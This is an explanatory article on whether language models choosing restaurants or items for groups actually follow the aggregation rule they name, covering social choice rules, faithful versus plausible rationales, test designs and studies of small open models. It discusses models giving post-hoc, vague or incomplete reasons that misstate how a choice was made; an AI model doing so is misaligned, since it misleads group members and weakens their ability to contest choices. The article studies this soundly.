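# Do language models choose for groups by the rule they say they used?

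## Aggregation rules, stated reasons and what counts as a mismatch

Social choice theory, a field within economics, mathematics and philosophy, studies procedures for combining several people's preferences into a single choice. Group recommender systems, which suggest a film, a playlist or a trip to several people at once, borrowed many of their methods from it. Language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text they receive, now do the same job in conversation. If three friends type in their tastes and ask for a restaurant, a language model will usually suggest one and give a reason.

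Companies have built products for this use. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) gave "finding a restaurant that fits everyone's tastes" as an example of a group decision. OpenAI is winding down that pilot, and nobody can start or join a new group chat from July 9, 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*). Microsoft (2025) announced a Copilot feature that lets up to 32 people share a conversation while the assistant proposes options and tallies votes. *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats* (Laguilles, 2026) describes a service that people can add to a group chat, where it weighs the participants' tastes and suggests places intended to suit the whole group. An assistant can tally votes or weigh tastes in several ways, and different ways can lead to different restaurants.

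### One table, four winners

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each rate four restaurants, W, X, Y and Z, out of 10 and ask a model to pick one. It picks W and tells them, "Most of you wanted it." The model is the *aggregator*, the person, program or model that turns several people's preferences into one choice. The members' ratings of every option form the *rating table*. "Most of you wanted it" is the *rationale*, the reason an aggregator gives the group for its choice. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that determines the group's choice from the members' preferences, and the model seems to be claiming that it used one.

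| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| First choices | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 17 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest rating | 8 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Ratings above 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

*Majority rule* chooses the option that most members rank first. Ana and Ben rank W first and Chloe ranks Z first, so W wins. W also beats each of the other three options two to one in a pairwise vote.

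Researchers use "majority" for different rules. Felfernig, Atas and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms for Group Recommendation*, call the count of first choices "plurality voting". Their "majority voting" takes the rating that most members gave each option and picks the option for which that rating is highest. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023) scores an option by the number of members who chose it, and calls that "majority". W wins under all of these rules in this table, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the result, but the rules can pick different winners in other tables.

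The *additive rule* (ADD) chooses the option with the highest sum of ratings. If $r_i(a)$ is member $i$'s rating of option $a$, then

$$a_{\text{ADD}} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i} r_i(a),$$

where "arg max" means the option for which the quantity after it is largest. X wins with 18, against 17 for W, 15 for Y and 12 for Z, although nobody ranks X first. Averaging gives the same order as adding, provided everyone rates everything, because it only divides each sum by the same number of people. Had Chloe skipped W, the two would part company. W would have a sum of 16 and an average of 8, X a sum of 18 and an average of 6, and the average would pick W while the sum still picked X.

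*Least misery* (LMS) looks only at each option's lowest rating and chooses the option for which that rating is highest:

$$a_{\text{LMS}} = \arg\max_{a} \min_{i} r_i(a).$$

Y wins because its lowest rating is 5, and no other option has a lowest rating above 4. According to *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles*, the rule assumes that a group is as satisfied as its least satisfied member. *Most pleasure* (MPL) chooses the option with the highest single rating, which is Z because Chloe rated it 10. *Approval voting* (APP) chooses the option with the most ratings above a set threshold. With a threshold of 4, that is Y, but a different threshold can produce a different winner.

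These rules use different parts of the table. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) classes ADD as consensus-based because it considers every rating, and LMS and MPL as "borderline" because each considers only a subset. If Ana raised her rating of W from 8 to 10, ADD would switch from X to W. W's score under least misery would stay the same, because its lowest rating would still be Chloe's 1.

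Each rule is defensible but has a known weakness. Felfernig and colleagues warn that least misery may select something "nobody hates but also nobody really likes", such as Y with its three fives, and that it lets a minority dictate the choice in a larger group. Most pleasure may select something that only a few people really like, as with Z. Under ADD, an individual's opinion counts for less as the group grows. Majority rule ignores how strongly Chloe dislikes W, which would win by the same margin if she had rated it 7 instead of 1.

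Four defensible rules therefore give four different winners from the same twelve ratings. A *conflict profile* is a rating table on which two rules each have a single winner and the winners differ. This table is a conflict profile for any two of majority rule, ADD, LMS and MPL. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) concludes from two-user tables on which ADD and LMS disagree that ratings alone do not determine a joint choice, and that somebody still has to decide how to combine them.

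Aggregation rules can also disagree when voters give no numerical ratings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which 21 voters rank four candidates. Candidate A has the most first places, 8, but the other 13 voters rank A last. Candidate C beats every rival head-to-head. Candidate B wins under the method of the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, which gives points for each place in a ranking (44 for B, 38 for C). Borda and his contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed over whether B or C should win, and theorists still do.

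"Most of you wanted it" is therefore a substantive claim. If the aggregator used majority rule, it had to choose W, given the table. If it used another rule, Chloe gets a wrong explanation of why she is eating at a place she rated 1. That matters for *contestability*, a member's practical ability to challenge a choice and have it changed if the challenge is right.

### Convincing reasons and true ones

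The uses of explanations in recommender systems include persuading customers to buy and helping users understand why the system recommended an item (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2024, *Explanations for Groups*). An explanation can do one of these well and the other badly.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an interpretation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly calls an explanation plausible if it fits human reasoning and understanding. For a group choice, a *plausible rationale* is one that readers find convincing, whether or not it is faithful, and a *faithful rationale* is one that names what actually produced the choice.

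In the restaurant example, a stated reason can be true and convincing but still unfaithful. Suppose a model always picks the first option in the list, whatever the ratings. It picks W, and its stated reason is that most of the group ranked W first. This is true according to the table, and Ana and Ben would accept it, but it is unfaithful because the count of first choices had no effect on the outcome. The faithful reason, that W came first in the list, would not convince anyone. A rationale written to fit a choice already made on other grounds is called a *post-hoc justification*.

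*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a design prone to this outcome. One component makes the decision, and a separate component, trained on examples of textual explanations, writes an explanation for it. This training rewards text that sounds right but doesn't guarantee that it is true of the decision. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying interpretation for the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

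*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Group choice from a rating table is easier to check than most cases. If the rationale names an exact rule, anyone with the table can work out what that rule requires and compare it with the model's choice. This comparison tests whether the choice fits the named rule, but not what caused the choice, and a rationale can be wrong about either.

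### Five kinds of mismatch

A stated reason can be wrong because the model miscalculated. The model prints that it added up the ratings and that W had the highest total, but W's total is 17 and X's is 18. It may have added the ratings but misread Chloe's 1 for W as a 3, which would raise W's total to 19. The rationale would then be faithful about the method, since an attempt at ADD did produce the choice. The error would be in what Du calls rule execution, the correct application of a specified procedure, and Chloe could correct it by adding three numbers.

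The same explanation can also hide a different fault. Suppose the model never added the ratings, chose W because two of the three members ranked it first, and then said W had the highest total. It would have followed a different rule from the one it named. Correcting the sum would not fix this, because the model did not use the sum, and on the next table it might again pick the majority's favourite and call it the highest total. In this example, checking the totals exposes the mismatch, but that check can fail. Felfernig and colleagues also list a multiplicative rule, which chooses the option with the highest product of ratings. In this table X has the highest product (196, against 125 for Y, 64 for W and 10 for Z) as well as the highest total. A model that multiplied the ratings, picked X and claimed it had the highest total would therefore pass every check of its claim against the table.

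Some rationales are too vague to fail a check. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, quote explanations such as "I recommended the most popular items" and others that call the items well-liked by the group. Of the four restaurants, "most popular" could describe W, which has the most first choices, X, which has the highest total, or Y, the only one that all three members rate above 4. Phrases that sound more exact can also be too vague. "Nobody is left unhappy" suggests least misery and therefore Y, but X also qualifies if a rating of 4 counts as not unhappy.

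A rationale may also be exact and correct but incomplete. Suppose the model picks W and prints that two of the three members ranked it first. This is true, and majority rule does require W. But the rationale omits a real influence if the model also gives extra weight to whoever is asking and Ana typed the request, or if it favours early items and W was listed first. *State over Tokens* (2025) calls reasoning text "incomplete" when it omits critical factors behind a model's answer. Calculations from this one table would not reveal the omission. Testing for it would require changing the suspected influence, for instance by letting Chloe ask or by moving W to the end of the list, and seeing whether the choice changed.

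The remaining kind of mismatch appears only across several choices. On Friday the model picks W because most of the group ranked it first. A week later the friends rate four new restaurants in exactly the same pattern, and the model picks the counterpart of Y because nobody rated it below 5. Each rationale fits its own choice and may even be faithful. But the group has no explanation for why the model used majority rule for one dinner and least misery for the next, and an aggregator that can change rules without explanation could justify any of the four options on this table. A change of rule can be reasonable. Du notes that how suitable a strategy seems can depend on how preferences are spread within the group, and if Chloe had developed a food allergy during the week, a switch to least misery would be sensible and the model would only have to give the allergy as its reason.

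### The order of choice and reason

A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each token from the request, the rating table and whatever it has already written. A reason written after a choice therefore cannot have shaped that choice. If a reply begins with "W" and continues with "because most of you ranked it first", the model produced the "W" before the reason was part of its input. So the layout of a request can matter. In their study of explanations, Waterschoot and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a "recommendation" and then an "explanation", and a model that fills in the fields in that order makes its recommendation before it writes any of the explanation. The explanation may still be faithful, just as a person who added up the ratings can report doing so truthfully afterwards.

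Text written before the choice can influence it. If the model writes out the four sums and then prints "X", the sums were in its input when it chose, and they may have determined the choice. But *State over Tokens* points out that written reasoning can present a valid path to an answer without being the computation that the model performed. A model could write out all four sums correctly and still print "X" for some reason that appears nowhere in the text.

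## What a choice can prove about the rule behind it

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle how it reached its choice, but the choice is also evidence. Suppose the model picks X for Ana, Ben and Chloe and writes, "Most of you ranked it first." If majority rule requires W on their table, the model did not apply majority rule correctly. It could still have tried to count first choices and miscounted. Telling the model to use majority rule on similar tables would show how often it makes that mistake.

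Now suppose the model picks W and gives the same reason. We would expect this if the reason were true, but also if the model always picked the first restaurant in the list, or if it added up the ratings but counted Ana's three times because she typed the request (W would then score 33 and X 32). Concluding from the choice of W that the model used majority rule would therefore be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

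The model did not choose W by correctly applying ADD, least misery or most pleasure, because each of those rules would have selected a different restaurant. A choice that matches the model's stated rule therefore supports that rule only to the extent that the other plausible rules would have led to a different choice.

### Rules that leave the same trace

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem with human decision makers. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, asked whether an observer can learn a policy maker's rule from past decisions. In their example, one option is worth 3 to one person and 0 to another, while a second option is worth 1 to each. The sum favours the first option and the minimum favours the second, so the decision rules out one of the two rules. If the second option had been worth 2 to each person, both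 rules would have favoured it, and choosing it would not have ruled out either.

Pardeshi and colleagues treat the sum, the product and the minimum as members of a single family, the power means. If every member of the group counts equally, the score of option $a$ is

$$M_p(a) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} r_i(a)^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where $n$ is the number of members and $p$ is a number that sets the rule. With $p = 1$ this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which puts options in the same order as the product of their ratings. Very large negative values of $p$ give the lowest rating, as in least misery, and very large positive values give the highest, as in most pleasure.

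On the restaurant table, X wins for every whole number $p$ from −4 to 1. W wins at 2 and 3, Z at 4 and above, and Y at −5 and below. A model that picks X might therefore be averaging, multiplying or using a rule in between that has no common name. Even more rules fit if the observer also allows unequal weights for the members.

An observer needs a conflict profile to tell two rules apart, and ordinary tables often don't provide one. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, compared the winners of several voting rules on 10,000 randomly generated elections. Borda's method and Copeland's rule, which picks the option that beats the most rivals head-to-head, gave identical winners in 85.7% of them. The closest pair of rules agreed in 95.7%. A model that used Borda's method but claimed to use Copeland's would pass about 86 out of 100 checks on such elections.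 Du avoids this problem by building an audit around tables on which ADD and LMS disagree.

A high match rate can even point to the wrong rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe an earlier experiment by Burka and colleagues, who trained a small neural network on the winners of plurality voting, the count of first choices. With three options and seven voters, the network's choices matched plurality 86% of the time, but they matched Borda's method, which it wasn't trained on, 95% of the time.

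The sum and the average always lead to the same choice when a table is complete, so only a table with missing entries can reveal that a model compared totals when it said it chose the "highest average."

The test also depends on having the ratings. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, considered an observer who sees how people divided sums of money but doesn't know how much each person valued the money. They looked at three theories: the division maximises the sum of the gains in utility, maximises their product, or does the best it can for the worst-off person. If everyone would get the same fixed amount when talks fail, any set of divisions either refutes all three theories or fits all three. The theories then predict only that everyone gets more when there is more money to divide. If the observer also knows the utilities, each theory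 makes predictions that the others don't. Similarly, if friends tell a chatbot only that they are "fine with Thai" or "not mad about pizza", someone defending its choice can supply whatever strengths of preference make the stated rule fit.

### From one table to a fingerprint

A single set of rankings can separate two rules if they pick different winners for it, but separating many rules takes many sets. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) had people choose for groups of five whose members had each ranked three options. If the names of the members and options don't matter, there are 42 different sets of rankings. There are therefore 3 to the power of 42, or about 100 billion billion, possible rules that pick one winner for each set.

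Nobody can test every possible rule, so Ambuehl and Bernheim drew up a list of plausible ones and worked out the choices each would make across all the possible rankings. They then matched each participant to the rule that best fit their choices, and searched the choices for clusters that would point to a rule missing from the list. They found only one such rule that accounted for more than 2% of participants, and it differed from a rule already on the list on one of 17 sets of rankings.

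Most participants chose as if they were using rules that favour compromise, and few chose as if they were following the majority. In a revised version of the paper, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambühl and Bernheim (2024) write that most people care more about sparing others their least-preferred outcome than about giving them their favourite.

The number of examples an observer needs depends on which rules are under consideration. According to a 2009 result by Procaccia and colleagues, summarised in *Learning to Elect* (2021), rules that give points for each place in a ranking, such as Borda's, can be learned efficiently from examples, while rules based on pairwise comparisons in general require exponentially many. For rules that choose a whole committee from approval votes, *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2021) found that a manageable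 number of examples is enough in principle, but gave strong evidence that no efficient method can find the rule from them. All of these results assume that the true rule belongs to a known family. That assumption may not hold for a language model, and a model that favours early items in a list is outside all of these families.

### A reason that fits every restaurant

A choice can contradict a rationale only if the rationale rules out some choices. "Most people liked it" could mean approval voting, in which the restaurant that the most members liked wins. But the rationale doesn't include a minimum rating that counts as liking.

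| "Liked" means a rating above | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Z |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | W |
| 5 or 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | W and X tie |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Y |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | X and Y tie |

Z, W and Y each win outright at some threshold. X never does, but it ties for first place when the threshold is 3, 5 or 6, and a model can break a tie in any way. So the model can defend any of these restaurants with the same four words. If it picks W and Chloe objects that she hated it, the model can answer that two people rated W above 7. It could defend Y by saying that everyone rated it above 4.

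If "most people" means more than half the group, the rationale rules out Z, which only Chloe rated above 1, but still allows W, X and Y. Fixing the threshold for "liked" before anyone sees the ratings solves this problem. If "liked" means a rating above 7, the rationale requires W, and a choice of Y would refute it.

### Why averages can hide the failures

Researchers can compare a model's stated reasons with its choices in two ways, which can give very different answers. They can count how often the model's explanations mention averaging, measure how closely its recommendations match ADD's overall, and see whether the two figures are similar. Or they can check whether the choice in each reply fits the rule named in that reply.

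In an invented example, a model chooses restaurants for eight dinners, each with a table on which ADD and LMS give different winners. In four replies it says it chose the highest total, and in the other four it says it protected the least happy person. It picks ADD's winner four times and LMS's winner four times.

| Invented example | Picked ADD's winner | Picked LMS's winner |
|---|---|---|
| Said "highest total" | 2 | 2 |
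| Said "protected the least happy person" | 2 | 2 |

The model names ADD in half its replies and follows ADD in half its choices, so the averages match exactly. But in four of the eight replies, the choice breaks the rule the model names. The averages would still match if all eight were wrong, with the model choosing LMS's winner whenever it cited the "highest total" and ADD's winner whenever it cited LMS. Overall figures can show that a model names a rule about as often as its choices resemble that rule, but a particular group can't use them to decide whether to believe the reason it got.

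Case-by-case checks need a baseline too, because some replies will match the stated rule by luck. If a model picked at random among four restaurants, it would choose the single winner under its stated rule 25% of the time. If its rationale were vague enough to allow three of the four, its pick would pass 75% of the time. Longer recommendations also overlap by chance, since five restaurants drawn at random from ten will include an average of 2.5 of any rule's top five.

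The baseline rises further when a model leans heavily towards one rule. Suppose a model names ADD in 90% of its replies and LMS in the rest, and independently picks ADD's winner 90% of the time and LMS's winner otherwise. The stated rule and the choice will still agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. Researchers can estimate this baseline in real data by shuffling the stated reasons among the replies many times and counting the matches after each shuffle. In the eight invented dinners, shuffling would give four matches on average, the same number the model achieved.

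### Changing one rating at a time

Suppose again that the model picks W and says that most of the group ranked it first. It could also have reached W in other ways, such as by using a sum that counts Ana three times or by habitually picking the first restaurant listed. A stronger test changes the table so that these explanations predict different results.

Changing one rating at a time can show whether a choice fits the stated rule, majority rule, or its rival, the sum that favours Ana. If Ben raises Z from 1 to 9, Z becomes his favourite as well as Chloe's, so majority rule switches from W to Z, but the sum stays with W. If Ben's rating is restored and Chloe raises X from 4 to 6, nobody's first choice changes, so majority rule stays with W. The sum switches to X, which now beats W by 34 to 33.

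| Possible explanation | Original table | Ben raises Z to 9 | Chloe raises X to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | W | Z | W |
| Sum with Ana counted three times | W | W | X |
| First restaurant listed | W | W | W |

The two changes separate all three explanations, which the original table couldn't do. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach that suits this kind of test. It models a deployed AI system as a function from people's preferences to an outcome and judges the system by how it responds to those preferences. The tester should also record the new rationale each time. If Chloe's change moves the choice to X and the new rationale is that X has the highest total, each reply may look fine alone, but the stated rule has changed along with the choice.

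Majority rule, ADD and LMS all ignore who gave which ratings, so swapping Ana's ratings with Chloe's should not change the winner. They also ignore the restaurants' names, so renaming the restaurants should change only the winner's name. Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran checks of this kind on neural networks that they had trained to imitate voting rules. One network reproduced plurality's winners about 95% of the time but passed the renaming check on only about 80% of elections. The check was demanding, since a single failure in 50 renamings counted against the network, but plurality itself never fails it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this the "mimicry–reasoning gap" and suggests that it arises partly because the principles behind a rule often matter only in rare cases, which a sample of ordinary elections may not contain.

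A language model's choice can vary even when the request stays the same. When Du sent the same prompt twice, the choice changed in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. A single switch from W to X after Chloe's change therefore proves little. The tester has to run both versions of the table many times and check whether the choice differs more often between versions than between repeats of the same version.

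A model that passes all of these tests may still only be behaving as if it followed the rule. Du cautions that the audit's labels have this limit, because a choice that agrees with ADD doesn't show that the model represented ADD internally or followed it. Some other process could give the same answers on every table tried so far and a different answer on the next. Changing a rating may also lead the model to change its method, and the test would then compare two methods instead of probing one.

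A model that reliably behaves as if it used majority rule might be good enough for Chloe, because she could predict which ratings would change the result. But the test examines the model's choice and gives little evidence about why the model stated that reason. A model could respond to first choices on every table and still write "most of you ranked it first" only because people expect to hear that after a group decision. To study how the stated reason relates to the choice, researchers insert outside cues that could sway the choice and check whether the reason mentions them.

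## Experiments on rating tables with small open models

A model that names one rule but picks another rule's winner may just have made an arithmetic mistake. Researchers can measure how often models make such mistakes by telling them which rule to use and checking their answers. Waterschoot and colleagues did this in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025). In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), they did not specify a rule and examined the models' recommendations and explanations.

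Both studies used small open models, which researchers can download and run on their own computers. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and are much less capable than the models of 2026. The three models that Du tested in 2026 made no errors applying ADD and LMS in 1,500 trials, although each table held only ten ratings.

### Following a given rule

Waterschoot and colleagues generated 1,000 groups of two, four or eight members and gave every member random ratings from 0 to 10 for 5, 10, 25 or 50 items, so each table held between 10 and 400 ratings. The items had names like "Item_7", so the models couldn't draw on anything they had read about real films or restaurants. For each group, the researchers picked ADD, approval voting, least misery or most pleasure at random, described the procedure in words, and asked four models for the winner, or all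 the winners if there was a tie.

Phi-4, the largest model at 14 billion parameters, got 83% right. Mistral, the smallest at 7 billion, got 73%, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 each got 56%. Across the four models, accuracy was highest for most pleasure (82%), followed by approval voting (69%), ADD (62%) and least misery (58%).

The scoring favors most pleasure, because an answer counted as correct if it included any one of the tied winners, and most pleasure produces many ties. If the ratings were whole numbers and all equally likely, about 27 of the 50 items in an eight-member group would have a 10 from at least one member. A model that named an item at random would then be right more than half the time. Under least misery, only about two of the 50 items would tie for first on average, so a random answer would nearly always be wrong. Some of the 24-point gap between the two rules may therefore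 come from the scoring. Waterschoot and colleagues chose this scoring method because a group needs only one recommendation in practice, and they acknowledge that requiring the full list of winners would lower the accuracies.

Naming too many items can also raise a model's score under this scoring. Mistral named 3.8 items on average, while the correct lists contained 2.87, and the researchers suggest that this may partly explain its good results on larger tables. Phi-4 named only 2.36 items on average, so its lead didn't come from naming too many.

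Table size mattered a great deal. Phi-4 was nearly perfect up to 80 ratings, but all four models did worse from 100 ratings onwards. Ana, Ben and Chloe's table has twelve ratings. If Phi-4 claimed to have added them up and then picked the wrong restaurant, an addition error would be an unlikely explanation, though it would be a very likely one for a table of 400 ratings.

Waterschoot and colleagues then changed the request to see whether Phi-4 would improve on its 57% accuracy for the 245 groups with 50 items.

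| Change to the request | Phi-4's accuracy on 50-item groups |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Ask for an explanation too | 59% |
| Use film titles as item names | 53% |
| Show three solved examples | 85% |

When asked for an explanation, Phi-4 got the right answer for only about five more groups, possibly because it named a winner before it explained anything. The original request asked for two fields, a strategy and a recommendation. The explanation was a third, which Phi-4 may have filled in last.

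The researchers checked the recommended items but didn't grade the explanations. At 59% accuracy, Phi-4 recommended a wrong item to about 100 of the 245 groups, and each reply should also have explained why the rule led to that item. Some of these replies may have described the rule correctly but recommended an item it didn't select. Others may have included a wrong total that a group member could have caught. Grading the explanations would have shown how often a model given the right rule still gives a group a false reason.

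The solved examples helped much more. Each gave a rating table and the correct answer under the same rule, without any working. With three in the prompt, Phi-4 reached 93% on tables of 100 ratings, 92% on 200 and 71% on 400. Its failures with the plain prompt therefore didn't reflect a fixed limit on its ability, and a test of whether a model can follow a rule may give very different results with a different prompt.

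The layout of the ratings also affected accuracy. When the prompt listed the ratings item by item, Phi-4 was right on 74% of the tables with 100 ratings, 53% of those with 200 and 40% of those with 400. When it listed them member by member, accuracy fell to 59%, 24% and 16%, possibly because each of these rules combines the ratings of a single item, and listing by member scatters those ratings across the prompt. People in a group chat usually state their preferences one person at a time, which is closer to the harder layout, though they rarely rate 50 things.

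### Choosing without a given rule

For *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot and colleagues generated 1,500 tables in which four group members rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100, with 500 tables of each size. They again used Llama 3.1 and Phi-4, and added Mistral NeMo and Gemma 3, which each have 12 billion parameters. The prompt told the model it was an expert in making and explaining group recommendations and asked for a top-ten list and an explanation, but it didn't name a rule. Even the smallest tables held 100 ratings, the size at which models had begun to falter when the researchers gave them a rule.

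The researchers compared each list with the top ten under ADD, most pleasure, least misery and approval voting. They used NDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain over ten places, a common measure for ranked lists. It gives credit for each item that belongs on the list, with more credit for items near the top. Its usual form is

$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)},$$

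where $g_k$ is the credit for the item in place $k$ and $B$ is the highest value that the sum can reach, so a perfect list scores 1. Suppose an item earns a credit of 1 if it is in the rule's top ten and 0 if it isn't. A correct item then adds 1 to the sum in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. A list with five correct items followed by five wrong ones scores 0.65, and the same list in reverse order scores 0.35.

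Waterschoot and colleagues also scored random lists as a baseline for the models. With 25 items, a random list scored about 0.67 against each rule, where a perfect score is 1. A model's score of 0.92 is therefore less impressive than it looks.

That baseline is surprisingly high. A random ten out of 25 items will include four of a rule's top ten on average, so with all-or-nothing credit the formula above gives 0.40. It gives 0.20 for 50 items and 0.13 for 75, but the reported baselines are about 0.52 and 0.41. The paper doesn't include the formula that the researchers used. They may have divided each list's score by the best score possible with only the correct items it contains, since a random list would then score about 0.70, 0.52 and 0.41, close to the reported numbers. This is a guess from the arithmetic. If it is right, a list with a single correct item in first place would score a perfect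 1. The scores are safer for comparing models and rules with one another than for judging how many items a list got right.

The table gives the average scores for 25, 50 and 75 items, in that order.

| | Llama 3.1 | Mistral NeMo | Gemma 3 | Phi-4 | Random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 0.92, 0.81, 0.77 | 0.89, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.91, 0.82, 0.72 | 0.91, 0.84, 0.81 | 0.67, 0.52, 0.41 |
| Most pleasure | 0.88, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.86, 0.73, 0.66 | 0.95, 0.84, 0.72 | 0.91, 0.81, 0.78 | 0.66, 0.52, 0.42 |
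| Least misery | 0.82, 0.72, 0.67 | 0.82, 0.72, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.66, 0.58 | 0.79, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.67, 0.52, 0.43 |
| Approval voting | 0.86, 0.74, 0.69 | 0.84, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.88, 0.76, 0.64 | 0.86, 0.78, 0.72 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.40 |

Every model's lists matched every rule better than random lists did, so the ratings influenced the recommendations. Llama's and Mistral's lists matched ADD best with 25, 50 and 75 items. Phi-4's matched ADD best with 50 and 75 items, but with 25 they matched most pleasure equally well. Gemma's lists were closer to most pleasure than to ADD with 25 and 50 items, and matched both equally well with 75.

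The scores fell as the number of items grew, which Waterschoot and colleagues attribute to the task getting more complex. The random lists' scores fell too, so part of the drop is due to a lower chance score. Llama's score against ADD dropped from 0.92 to 0.77, but its lead over the random list grew from 0.25 to 0.36.

All the models also scored fairly well against rules that they probably weren't using, because the rules overlap. If all ratings are equally likely and independent, the sum of an item's four ratings has a correlation of about 0.71 with the highest rating and with the lowest. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) A model that only added ratings would therefore produce lists similar to those of most pleasure and least misery. Waterschoot and colleagues don't report how closely the rules' own lists match each other. Without knowing how a correct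 ADD list would score against most pleasure, we can't tell whether Phi-4's 0.91 against that rule reflects anything other than adding.

### What the explanations mentioned

The prompt asked for an explanation that someone with no knowledge of recommender systems could understand, along with an example of the procedure. Four models and 1,500 tables produced 6,000 explanations, too many to read by hand, so the researchers used a program that labeled them by searching for keywords such as "average". The program allowed for small differences in spelling, checked for negations such as "did not average" and could give one explanation several labels.

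To check the program, the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen explanations by hand. Agreement between their labels and the program's, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.76 would mean that the program and the researchers agreed 88% of the time. This is good enough for broad comparisons between models, but some individual labels will be wrong, and a single figure doesn't show which labels are the least reliable.

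Here are the percentages of explanations that received each label, again for 25, 50 and 75 items.

| | Llama 3.1 | Mistral NeMo | Gemma 3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 21.4, 40.6, 73.8 | 67.4, 86.4, 78.4 | 74.2, 83.6, 79.2 | 97.2, 98.6, 94.4 |
| Similarity | 26.2, 43.2, 74.8 | 1.4, 4.8, 0.8 | 4.8, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Diversity | 14.8, 13.0, 5.6 | 11.2, 35.8, 63.8 | 26.8, 23.2, 26.0 | 28.0, 30.4, 46.2 |
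| Undefined popularity | 76.2, 55.8, 23.0 | 24.6, 10.2, 21.6 | 23.8, 15.8, 18.0 | 2.2, 1.4, 6.4 |

"Undefined popularity" covers explanations that call the items popular or well-liked without giving a measure or a threshold. A group member could not have checked an explanation this vague. Llama's explanations received this label for 76.2% of the 25-item tables, while Phi-4's almost never did.

Llama's explanations became more specific as the tables grew, but its recommendations didn't move closer to the averages. With 25 items, its lists matched ADD better than any other model's, yet only about a fifth of its explanations mentioned averaging. With 75 items, almost three-quarters did, but its lists matched ADD less well, even after allowing for chance. Llama covered about 76% of the distance from the random list's score to a perfect score with 25 items, and 61% with 75. These figures can't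 show whether Llama averaged more often on the larger tables but made more mistakes, or used much the same method throughout and described it differently.

The mentions of diversity are harder to believe. Once the tables reached 75 items, 63.8% of Mistral's explanations and 46.2% of Phi-4's mentioned it. But the items had no genre, description or real name and differed only in their ratings, so a list of them could not be diverse in the way that a mix of comedies and thrillers is. A model could have chosen items that appealed to different members and called the result diverse, but nothing in the published results shows that any model did.

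Similarity is a little different because a program can calculate from a rating table how alike two members or items are. Recommender systems often use this to predict missing ratings, but in these tables every member had rated every item. Llama's explanations still mentioned similarity for 74.8% of the 75-item tables. Given how common each label was, the explanations for at least 48.6% of those tables must have mentioned both similarity and averaging.

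Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models were combining several procedures, balancing average ratings against similarity and diversity, and that this could partly explain why the match with ADD weakened on larger tables. This assumes that the models' explanations accurately describe how they chose, which is the question being tested. The weaker match may have a simpler explanation, since the first study found that models of this size make more mistakes on larger tables even with clear instructions. The models may have mentioned similarity and diversity because the prompt referred to group recommendations and recommender systems. Articles about recommender systems often discuss both ideas, and a model trained on them could repeat the terms without using either idea to make its list.

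The researchers also tested whether the models treated like-minded groups differently from divided ones, comparing the 242 groups whose members' ratings were most alike with the 236 whose ratings were furthest apart. The models' choices generally matched the rules slightly better for the like-minded groups, but their explanations did not clearly differ. For example, averaging came up in 42% of Llama's explanations for divided groups and 40% for like-minded ones. This is a weak test because all the ratings were random. The like-minded groups were only those whose random numbers happened to be closest, and they probably had much less in common than a group of friends would.

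### Where the reasons and the lists disagree

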